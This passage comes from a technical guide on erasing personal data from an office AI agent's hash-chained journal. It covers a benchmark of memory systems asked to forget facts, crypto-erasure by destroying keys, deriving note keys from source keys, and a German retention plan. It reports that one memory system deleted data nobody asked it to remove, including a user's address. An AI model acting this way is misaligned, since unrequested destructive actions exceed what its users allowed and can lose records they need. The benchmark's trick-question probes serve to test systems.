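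Asking a system questions does reveal other faults. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 requests to forget something in 50 invented conversations. They tested six memory systems, as well as models given the full conversation. The models used included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A system passed a request if it forgot what the user had named, remembered three unrelated facts, could learn similar new facts, and resisted attempts to trick it into revealing the forgotten information. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

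The systems failed in different ways. A simple retrieval system stored the request to forget as another message and kept the fact. When Mem0 failed, it usually repeated the exact detail it had been asked to forget. With GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted information nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. When a user updated a fact, systems with the two newer models mostly gave the new value, but they returned the old one when asked trick questions.

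All these requests arrived as ordinary chat messages, which the memory system had to recognise as instructions to delete. The results don't show what happens when an administrator uses a delete function. They are a good reason not to leave erasure to the agent, which should pass Ms Krüger's letter to the data protection officer.

Xie and colleagues also ran each conversation without the request, which the office can copy. The tester feeds the same mail to two test copies of the agent and erases the remark from one. She then asks both directly about Ms Krüger's health and indirectly why this supplier's invoices were late in spring. If the untouched copy doesn't mention the illness either, the other copy's silence proves nothing. (For the same reason, the benchmark's best score for resisting trick questions, 35.7%, doesn't mean that the other 64.3% leaked. A system also lost credit if it had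 not revealed the fact in the run without the request.)

### Destroying the key instead of the text

The journal's safeguards make it hard to erase anything. Removing the apology from entry 7350 would break the hash chain, and nobody can remove it from the write-once copy until the protected period ends.

Crypto-erasure avoids both problems. The harness encrypts each payload under its own key before it writes the entry, stores the keys elsewhere, and computes the chain's digests from the encrypted text. To erase a payload, it destroys that payload's key. The encrypted text stays in the journal, the write-once copy and the backups, so every digest still matches, but nobody can decrypt it.

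Kodathala uses the word for a slightly different method in his authorisation gateway, aiAuthZ. The gateway encrypts all sensitive fields under one master key. When a payload reaches the end of its retention period, the gateway empties the encrypted field, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain stays valid because its hashes cover a digest of the content rather than the encrypted text. But the gateway keeps the master key, so somebody with that key and a backup from before the redaction could still read the payload.

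A digest of the original content also lets someone check guesses at that content, as do the digests in a Merkle proof. If an erased entry recorded a payment of at most 10,000 euros to a known account, there are only a million possible amounts in cents, and a program that computes a million digests a second finds the right one within a second. Including a random number in the digested content prevents this, but the number has to be stored inside the encrypted payload so that it becomes unreadable together with the content. Digests of the encrypted text are safe from such guessing once the key is gone.

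Destroying the key doesn't erase anything the harness left unencrypted. If the subject line "Sick leave J. Krüger" is outside the encrypted payload, it stays readable, and removing it later would break the chain. The builder therefore has to decide which fields to encrypt before the first entry is written. The entry number, the date, the digests and a neutral code for the retention period can stay unencrypted, but senders, subject lines and amounts belong in the payload.

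The store of keys needs backups too, or a disk failure would erase the whole journal. If those backups last 30 days, somebody could restore Ms Krüger's key for 30 days after the harness destroys it, so the office should give her the later date as the date of erasure.

The agent's own text is the hardest to cover, since destroying the key to entry 7350 doesn't affect a note that repeats it. Ameur and colleagues solve this by computing the key to each note from the keys to everything the model had in view when it wrote the note:

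*k*(note) = H(*k*₁ ‖ *k*₂ ‖ … ‖ *r*)

Here *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on are the keys to those items, and *r* is a secret value for the note itself. The system recomputes *k*(note) each time it needs the key. Once it can no longer compute *k*₁, it can't open the note or anything derived from the note, even in a forgotten backup.

Deleting every note that draws on an erased message also removes harmless notes. If a note draws on *f* messages and the office erases a random share *p* of all messages, the note is lost with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*f*. For *p* = 1%, that is about 4% when *f* is 4 and 63% when *f* is 100. In the experiment, when a model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each summary drew on 182 messages on average, and erasing 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of what the model had written. When the model instead wrote facts from four messages at a time, the loss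 was 3.8%.

Small portions were also better for answering questions. Before any erasure, they scored 31.8 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 27.8 for whole sessions. Erasing 1% of messages lowered the scores to 30.7 and 13.8. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages took 19 minutes and brought the whole-session score back to 27.9. The office agent should therefore write its notes from one invoice or one short exchange at a time.

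Destroying an entry's key doesn't erase information that other entries repeat. If the supplier mentioned the operation again in a May email, the office has to find that email separately. Destroying the key also doesn't recall an email that the agent has already sent. The GDPR doesn't define erasure or mention keys, so the office should also ask its data protection authority whether it accepts this method.

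### A retention plan for the invoice agent

Most erasure should happen without anyone asking. A single retention period for the whole journal would be either too short for tax records or far too long for remarks about people's health. The plan below assumes an office in Germany, where the legal periods run from the end of the calendar year. The shorter periods are suggestions.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
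|---|---|---|
| payment evidence: invoice, approval, account check, payment request, bank's reply | 8 years | tax law |
| business correspondence, such as price agreements and complaints | 6 years | tax and commercial law |
| other mail and remarks about people | 90 days | long enough to settle most questions about an invoice |
| model outputs and the text the agent retrieved | until the annual audit is finished, at most 18 months | shows why the agent made a payment |
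| agent's notes and summaries | 90 days unless someone renews them, and never longer than their sources | only the agent's daily work needs them |
| embeddings and caches | no longer than the text behind them | they can reveal that text |
| backups, including those of the keys | 30 days | recovery after a failure |
| entry numbers, dates and digests | as long as the chain | proves that nobody removed an entry |

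One email can fall into two rows of the retention table, so the harness should encrypt each message's body and attachment under different keys. A model can suggest the row for a new message, but a wrong choice can destroy tax records or keep a medical detail for eight years. A person should choose the row for any message with an invoice number in its body.

Some entries have to be kept longer than the period in their own row. Entry 212, the finance manager's 5,000-euro limit, authorised payments throughout 2026. The office needs it for as long as it has to keep the record of the last of those payments, even if she changes the limit next year. The harness can use the links to give each entry that authorised a payment at least the same retention period as the payment.

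A nightly job can apply the plan. It lists the payloads that have reached their date in the plan, leaves out those under a legal hold, and waits 14 days before destroying the keys, because nobody can undo that step once the backups have expired. It then adds an entry that identifies the erased payloads by number and gives the rule that applied. An auditor who finds an unreadable payload can check these entries to see whether it was erased under the plan.

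Under this plan, the job would have listed the apology about Ms Krüger's operation on 13 July even if she had never written. Invoice 1171 stays readable until the end of 2034.
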